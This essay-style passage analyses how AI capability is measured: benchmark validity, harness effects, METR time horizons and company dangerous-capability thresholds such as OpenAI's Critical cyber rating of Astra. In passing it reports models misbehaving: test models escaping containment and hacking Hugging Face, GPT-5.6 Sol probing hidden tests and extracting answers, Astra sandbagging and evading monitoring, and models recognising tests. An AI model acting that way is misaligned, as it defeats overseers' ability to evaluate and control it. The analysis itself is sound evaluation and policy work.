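Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the search is misguided because no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. A company may build a remarkable system, but others must then redesign their products, jobs and rules around it, which can take decades. People therefore can't use a definition based on capability to predict when the economy will change, and they can apply one based on effects only after those effects appear. They contrast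 AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test in 1945 left no doubt that something had changed.

Their argument is strongest for economic growth, which does depend on millions of businesses adopting the technology. Some harms can occur much sooner, before any customer adopts it. According to Axios, OpenAI models under test escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, an incident disclosed in July 2026. The models did this through skill at hacking, so the incident is a better reason to watch for particular dangerous abilities than to watch for AGI.

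In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the shared term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement, and that a goal this vague encourages bad science because almost any result can count as progress towards it. They say the goal also lets a small group make value choices, such as which human abilities are worth automating, while treating them as technical questions. They want researchers to pursue more specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them.

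One can accept much of this and still want to measure general ability. The ten scores for GPT-5, for example, show that the model had nearly full marks for knowledge and none for storing memories. Researchers can compare the next model with it ability by ability, without deciding whether 57 is close to AGI. Such a profile is less helpful to a legislator, who eventually needs a yes or a no, although a law could set a separate limit for each ability that matters.

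A threshold for dangerous AI would differ from the threshold for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues liken a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and they only call a system AGI if it is good at all ten abilities in their definition. How dangerous a system is may depend instead on its strongest ability. The same paper lists "pandemic AI", which could design and produce a new pathogen, and "cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids, as systems that might arrive before or after AGI. Either could lack some of the ten abilities, such as auditory processing or long-term memory.

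## Benchmark scores and task length as stand-ins for capability

A law that set a separate limit for each ability would need a way to measure each one, usually a benchmark. A benchmark score is a useful sign of what a future model can do only if it meets three conditions. The tasks must be a fair sample of the ability being measured. Other factors, such as leaked answers or faulty marking, must not change the score much. The scale must also extend far enough to cover the models that worry people, which will probably be better than any that existed when the test was written.

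### Whether the tasks are a fair sample

The largest check of how researchers choose benchmark tasks is *Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 papers. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each, they recorded which ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers, and what evidence its authors gave that it worked.

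The GSM8K benchmark, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the key. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of reasoning is assuming that the word problems represent all the reasoning the test leaves out.

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of the papers defined the ability they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3 per cent, all the tasks came from data that was easy to get, and another 27 per cent got some of their tasks that way. Only 17.1 per cent used any random sampling. Just over half of the papers gave evidence of construct validity. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the others had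 little means of judging whether one model scored higher than another by chance.

Readily available tasks can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper. A model's score on AIME questions therefore doesn't predict how well it will do with large numbers, which are harder for language models.

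These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as famous ones. But the famous ones have similar problems, and the abilities people most want to measure are often the least well defined. Lassiter and Bent (2026) find in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have no standard definition of an AI "agent". OpenAI's definition emphasises completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises a model's control over its own process and tools. Two benchmarks for agents may therefore test different abilities.

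### Whether something else moves the score

For about two years, developers used SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. It contains 500 problems, each based on a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the faulty code and has to write a repair that passes tests it cannot see.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The company had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers checking each problem. It concluded that 59.4 per cent of them had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to pass. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given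 in the bug report, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the bug reports did not ask for.

These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Most of the apparent room for improvement was therefore in problems that a good programmer could fail.

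OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. It used GPT-5 to test three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material, and all three reproduced parts of the original problems or repairs. Google's model produced details of the description and the repair when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model reproduced a setting from the release notes of a later version of the software, and the hidden tests required that setting.

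Unfair tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but nobody can correct for the two separately, because leaked answers help most on the unfair problems. A model that has memorized the original repair can reproduce a function name that a programmer who hadn't seen the repair would have to guess.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in its next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A team of AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

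A pass rate of 80.3 per cent means that the model failed about 144 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. The agents found only about 30 broken tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete repair can pass. The model must have passed the rest of the broken tasks it passed by guessing the unstated requirements, or by remembering or finding them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' version histories.

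OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people use, but it described specific faulty problems in enough detail for other programmers to check them. It also uses such scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release, so errors in either direction matter.

### Whether the scale goes far enough

Even a fair and accurate test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Two recent benchmarks that were meant to be very hard lasted less than that:

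| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Best score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | 0.37% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) gives both FrontierMath scores in the table, but they are for different versions of the test. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, and Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 has 43, after a revision that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version, a figure OpenAI rounds to 98. It then solved the one problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

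ARC-AGI-3 is the latest version of François Chollet's test of how efficiently a system learns. The player gets a simple game without instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring rule, which compares the number of actions the AI takes on each level with a human baseline and squares the ratio:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

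If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1 per cent for that level. An AI that eventually solves every game by trying everything will still score very low.

Accounts of the baseline differ. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it at launch as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, now describes it as the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to match. An easier baseline would raise scores, but it could explain only a small part of a rise from below 1 per cent to above 60.

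Some of the rise may come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the test's format became public, scored 30.2 per cent in July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this score with the model's result on Witness, a private set of similar games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 only tied with two other models on Witness, and it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre, which a developer can do without seeing any of the test's questions.

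Both benchmarks also gave little information when they were new, because every model scored close to zero. A regulator can use a benchmark only after scores have risen from near zero and before they saturate. For ARC-AGI-3 this period was about six months on the more generous set-up, and few legislatures could pass a law that quickly.

### One model with several scores

The two September scores for ARC-AGI-3 are for the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published them on the same day. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can see, remember and do.

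According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's Standard harness treats every company's models alike. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also lets the model keep its private reasoning between moves, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter, and the Provider Adapter run cost about $7,000 less. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter.

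OpenAI had complained about this in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, work out the game afresh after every move. When OpenAI turned on the two memory settings that it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. People have solved every game, but OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

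Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. Many reports of Astra's release compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web acknowledged making this mistake in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase.

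Chollet objects to special harnesses because they can contain human intelligence in place of the model's. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game with a hand-built harness and zero on an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter differs because its general memory contains no hints about any particular game.

The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the higher score is better for assessing danger, because a person who misuses a model will give it whatever memory and tools help most. A low score on a harness that discards the model's reasoning is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, since the harness may have kept the ability from showing. Testers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation". A legal limit of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered Astra on one harness and missed it on the other, so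 such a law would also have to specify the harness.

### Task length in human time

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tried to avoid saturation by measuring models in hours instead of percentages. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

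METR begins by paying people with the right expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timing them. The length of a task is the average time of those who succeed (a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts). A model then attempts the same tasks. Its success rate tends to fall as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to success against the logarithm of task length. If t is the length of a task and P is the chance that the model succeeds, the curve can be written as:

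P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The number k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

METR uses task length because models have more trouble carrying out a long series of steps than performing any one of them. METR's summary of the same name (2025) reports that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The horizon refers to this human time, and the model itself may take much less. A given horizon also doesn't mean that people can leave the model alone for that long, since it fails at half of the tasks of that length.

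Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how much the success rate matters. On METR's original set of tasks, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two figures are enough to calculate the rest of the curve. The formula implies that the odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal (h/t)^k. At 80 per cent the odds are 4 to 1, h is 289 minutes and t is 27 minutes, so:

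4 = (289/27)^k, which gives k = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585

With this slope, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third. At 95 per cent success the odds are 19 to 1:

t = 289 / 19^(1/0.585) ≈ 1.9 minutes

If the curve holds, a person who needed Opus 4.5 to succeed 95 per cent of the time could give it only tasks that take a human about two minutes or less. For 99 per cent, the limit falls to about seven seconds. Both figures are calculated from METR's two horizons, not measured, and they are sensitive to the shape of the curve. A few failures on very short tasks, perhaps because of a badly worded instruction, would flatten the curve and make the model look much less reliable than it is.

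The actual results were also less regular than the fitted curve. One reader of METR's data pointed out that Opus 4.5 had solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. A logistic curve cannot fall and then rise, so it smooths out such variation. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's 50 per cent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

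The horizon also depends on which tasks are in the set. In January 2026 METR introduced a new set, Time Horizon 1.1, and remeasured older models. METR (2026) reports that estimates for the same models rose by 11 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 55 per cent for GPT-5, but fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4. The new figures also made progress look faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 instead of every 165.

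### Measurements beyond sixteen hours

A scale of hours has no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure long horizons only with long tasks. The Decoder counted five tasks of 16 hours or more among the 228 in the new set. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

The next difficulty was cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In some tasks Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

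| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row reaches 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

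The choice of method would matter a great deal if the horizon triggered a legal duty. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Two working weeks are about 80 hours. Sol's horizon is far below that by METR's usual method, slightly below it by the second, and more than three times as long by the third.

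METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An estimate is weaker evidence than a timed result, but timing several experts on a task that lasts weeks would be very expensive. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's report that recent models, including Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

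### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose some pupils sat an easy exam, others a hard one, and a few sat both. The pupils who sat both show how much harder the second exam was, so a teacher can put everyone on one list. The Epoch Capabilities Index links AI benchmarks in a similar way, through the models that have taken more than one of them. In simplified form:

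expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is another S-shaped curve, rising from 0 to 1. Epoch estimates C, D and a together. When models saturate one benchmark, results from harder ones can extend the scale upwards, so the index can stay useful longer than any single test in it. But a leaked or broken benchmark distorts the estimate of C.

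Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall index scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the mathematics version of the index, Astra leads with a record 170, but on the software version it scores 164 to Fable's 167. An overall score hides such differences, which is a drawback if a system's danger depends on its strongest ability.

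People also use the index to measure how fast AI is progressing. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on that study, gives the study's central estimate as about twice the earlier rate of progress, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and describes this as a doubling of Anthropic's progress on the index.

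Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can support claims such as "progress has doubled." These claims require a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Nobody has shown that the step from 150 to 155 is as large as the step from 160 to 165. If points are easier to gain near the top, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the scale.

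Lewis's objection matters less for a legal threshold, which only needs the index to rank models correctly. But no score on the index corresponds to a particular harm. Nobody can explain what a model scoring 170 could do to a city that a model scoring 160 could not, so a legislator would have no reason to set the limit at 165 rather than 160 or 175.

### Whether benchmarks measure what is easy to score

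The best argument for benchmarks is that people who disagree on other questions can still check the results. Critics could not test Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived, whereas ARC Prize published its testing code and a table of Astra's scores at every setting. ARC Prize had also announced at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove that a system was AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it declined in September to call Astra AGI. Benchmark results can also show that a test's designers were wrong. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI, but on the Provider Adapter harness Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

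This argument is weaker than it looks because models can memorise a fully public test. Epoch and ARC Prize therefore keep some of their problems private, so outsiders have to trust them. Outsiders also have to trust METR, which tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

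Critics also make the more basic complaint that benchmarks consist of work that is easy to mark. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with an answer key. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's test the best available for predicting very capable AI, but objects that the test's tasks are unrealistic. The writer Ramez Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it completing much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart predict, and that the gap is growing.

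For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a critic of treating AGI as a milestone, welcomed these more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America. Developers can train models by trial and error on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, so it would not be surprising if models improved fastest on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

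The critics are probably right that time horizons overstate how much ordinary office work a model can do. But their best evidence comes from inside the companies, so outsiders cannot repeat it, and Naam acknowledges that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. The bias towards checkable work also matters less for some dangers than for others. A model trying to break into a computer either gets in or doesn't, so testers can score hacking about as easily as programming. Running a secret political campaign for a year takes judgement that no current benchmark measures well.

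Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of looking for one definitive test, and METR did something like this with Sol. It trusted none of the three horizons, but it looked at other benchmark scores from OpenAI and at the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion is more reasonable than any of the three horizons, but it depends on METR's judgement, and another evaluator might have drawn a different conclusion from the same numbers.

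## Dangerous-capability thresholds in company safety policies

No benchmark score corresponds to a particular harm, so AI companies also start with a harm, describe the ability a model would need to help cause it, and promise safeguards once a model has that ability. Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat, to address risks that did not exist yet but could appear quickly. Anthropic calls its promises "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model exceeds a stated level of ability, the company must protect it better.

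A dangerous-capability threshold can cover models of any design, as Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine can, but it is much narrower.

### From scenario to verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a scenario in which AI leads to harm, and sets thresholds for the kind of ability involved only if the scenario meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the AI to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not have caused with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, three kinds of ability qualified: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

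These conditions leave some dangers without a threshold. OpenAI put a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown on a separate list for further research because it did not think the scenarios were mature enough. It removed persuasion from the framework because the risks did not fit its criteria. A model's ability to run a secret political campaign for a year, however strong, would therefore not cross any threshold.

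The second step is to describe the ability, and the third is to test for it. OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand that suggests a model may have the ability. For biological weapons, the tests include questions about how to fix failed laboratory procedures. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

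The last step is to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, which the scores don't settle automatically. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. The threshold is therefore an operational definition only up to this last step, since an outsider who repeated every test would get the same scores but could still reach a different verdict.

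### How the companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its version of July 2026, covers some of the same dangers, as does Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its version of September 2025. The main thresholds are:

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Significantly" helps people with basic technical training | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at "severe scale" |
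| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel" threat, or does all the work without people | Replaces the rare specialist a well-funded team would otherwise need | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No separate threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at "severe scale" |
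| AI research | High: equals giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: acts as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, probably because of AI | Progress is "substantially" faster than in the past, or AI can do the work of any team improving AI |

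The policy gives no number for "significantly." Suppose one in a hundred science graduates who tried to make a known weapon would succeed with a library and the internet, and two in a hundred would succeed with a model's help. The model would double their chances, but 98 in a hundred would still fail. Two people could read the policy correctly and still disagree about whether this help is significant.

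The term "novice" is also unclear. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. A biology graduate who has worked in a laboratory for two years and one who has never worked in one could both qualify. A model might add little to the first graduate's skill and a great deal to the second's, or the second might be unable to follow its advice.

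"Counterfactual" means that the help counts only if the person could not have got it anyway. OpenAI therefore compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and for new weapons Anthropic compares it with a world that has nothing better than the AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the one before it. Ten models in a row could then each add a little help without any crossing the threshold, even if the tenth was very dangerous. But the comparison with a fixed date gets harder to run each year, as fewer people work without AI and search engines build it in.

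The word "novel" in a weapons threshold could cover anything from a slightly modified known agent to one unlike anything in nature. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new weapons to describe whom the model would replace. The threshold now applies if a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, and if the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. People can still disagree about whether a model replaces a specialist, but they no longer have to agree on what counts as new.

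### What a test result can show

A high score doesn't prove that a model has the dangerous ability. The answers may have leaked into its training data, or the test may leave out the hardest part of the task. For example, a model that correctly answers written questions about laboratory work may still be unable to guide a beginner through a week of it.

A low score proves even less, because a model can have an ability that doesn't appear in a particular test. The result depends on how well the testers elicit the ability. OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could get from a model by using the strongest settings and the best available supporting software, and by testing a version that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to elicit the ability.

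Even simple techniques can matter a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 10 per cent of attempts and a tester lets it try once. It will usually fail. An attacker who lets it try 20 times has a chance of at least one success of:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success, which is easy when the task is to break into a computer. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its tests and found that it had run some without this technique or without asking the model to reason step by step. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) sees a low risk that these tests seriously underestimated the models.

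A model can also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under its framework, OpenAI can respond by finding a test that overcomes the sandbagging or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could really do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform without being caught.

Models also sometimes recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote during some safety tests that it thought it was being tested. This resembles Martin's live wire, which went dead whenever anything touched it. Such recognition matters more when testing whether a model *would* carry out an attack than when testing whether it *can* write one, because a good result on the second test is hard to fake.

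### A trial with novices

Whether a model helps novices is a question of cause and effect, so the most direct way to test thresholds based on such help is to give some novices a model and others none. Hong and colleagues ran this kind of trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The participants attempted physical laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

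On the main measure, completing the whole workflow, 5.2 per cent of the group with AI succeeded (about four people), compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without it (about five). Someone who had seen only the models' scores on written biology tests would probably have expected the AI group to do clearly better.

However, so few people succeeded that the size of the effect remains very uncertain. By a rough calculation from these figures, the data are compatible with AI raising the success rate by six or seven percentage points, which would double it. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they added after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have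 made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

"Significant" also means different things in the trial and in Anthropic's policy. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance could easily explain the gap between the groups. In the policy, significant help is help that is large enough to matter. Even if a larger trial showed that the true effect is 1.4, someone would still have to decide whether that much help is significant in the policy's sense.

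The average novice may also be the wrong person to study. If a thousand people wanted to make a weapon, the danger would come from the few most able and persistent, who might get far more help from a model than a typical volunteer would. The trial also used models from mid-2025. It is good evidence that models with high scores on biology questions did not make ordinary beginners competent in the laboratory that summer, but it can't establish that the models of late 2026 fall below the threshold.

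### "Cannot rule out" as a rule

A company unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can wait for proof that it has, or apply safeguards until there is good evidence that it hasn't. Under the second rule, the company treats a model as dangerous if it "cannot rule out" that the model is.

Whether this is sensible depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, M the cost of leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and F the cost of restricting a harmless one. The company should then add safeguards when:

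pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

If leaving a dangerous model unrestricted is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should restrict any model with at least a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose it restricts a hundred models that each have a 5 per cent chance. About 95 of these restrictions will be false alarms, but restricting all hundred will still have been the right decision. Nobody knows precisely how bad either error would be, so people who agree about a model's abilities can disagree about whether to restrict it.

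Anthropic used the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the agent as High for biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) later reported the "high" rating without this qualification.

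According to the same article, OpenAI extended this caution to cyberattacks. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and a successor scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. This was prudent, but if a company treats every model as High, outsiders can no longer use the label to identify the models that really are.

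False alarms also do direct harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some not obviously connected to hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing cost of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. A restriction can therefore leave some people less safe, and F must include that harm as well as lost time and money.

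### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical cyber capability. The company had decided this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It tightened security, set up monitors to read the model's written reasoning, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and not yet a classification.

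The classification came on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public only that summer. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and in an operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

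OpenAI concluded from this that Astra met the threshold. The evidence that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws is strong, because a working attack is unlikely to be a memorised answer. The published examples less clearly establish that Astra can do this in "many" critical systems, at every level of severity and without human intervention, as the first part of the Critical definition requires. OpenAI may have evidence that it would be unwise to publish. The gap is also less worrying than it would be in a verdict that a model was safe, because wrongly concluding that Astra met the threshold would lead to more protection.

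OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework contained no such standard, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold. But in August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework while its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

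OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls. It held back a larger training run for future versions until 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place. When it declared Astra Critical four days later, it already considered the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

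Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt begins. If it begins when a model is judged to have reached the threshold, OpenAI had nothing to halt, because the safeguards were ready by then. But the threshold describes an ability, and Astra probably had much of that ability before the judgment was made. If the duty begins when a model has the ability, some of the work in August should have stopped until the new standard existed. The framework calls for "extreme caution" with models that are likely to reach Critical, but doesn't clearly require a halt. So while a company is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold, only this weaker rule may apply.

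OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra on the model's behaviour as well as its capabilities. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also set hard or impossible hacking tasks and left other systems exposed as bait. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach the bait in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised the bait would produce the same result, so the test is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave than the working attacks were of its ability.

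### Claude Opus 5.5 and the doubling of progress

In the same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for new ones. These thresholds are labeled CB-1 and CB-2, respectively, in the model's system card, the document that reports its test results. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

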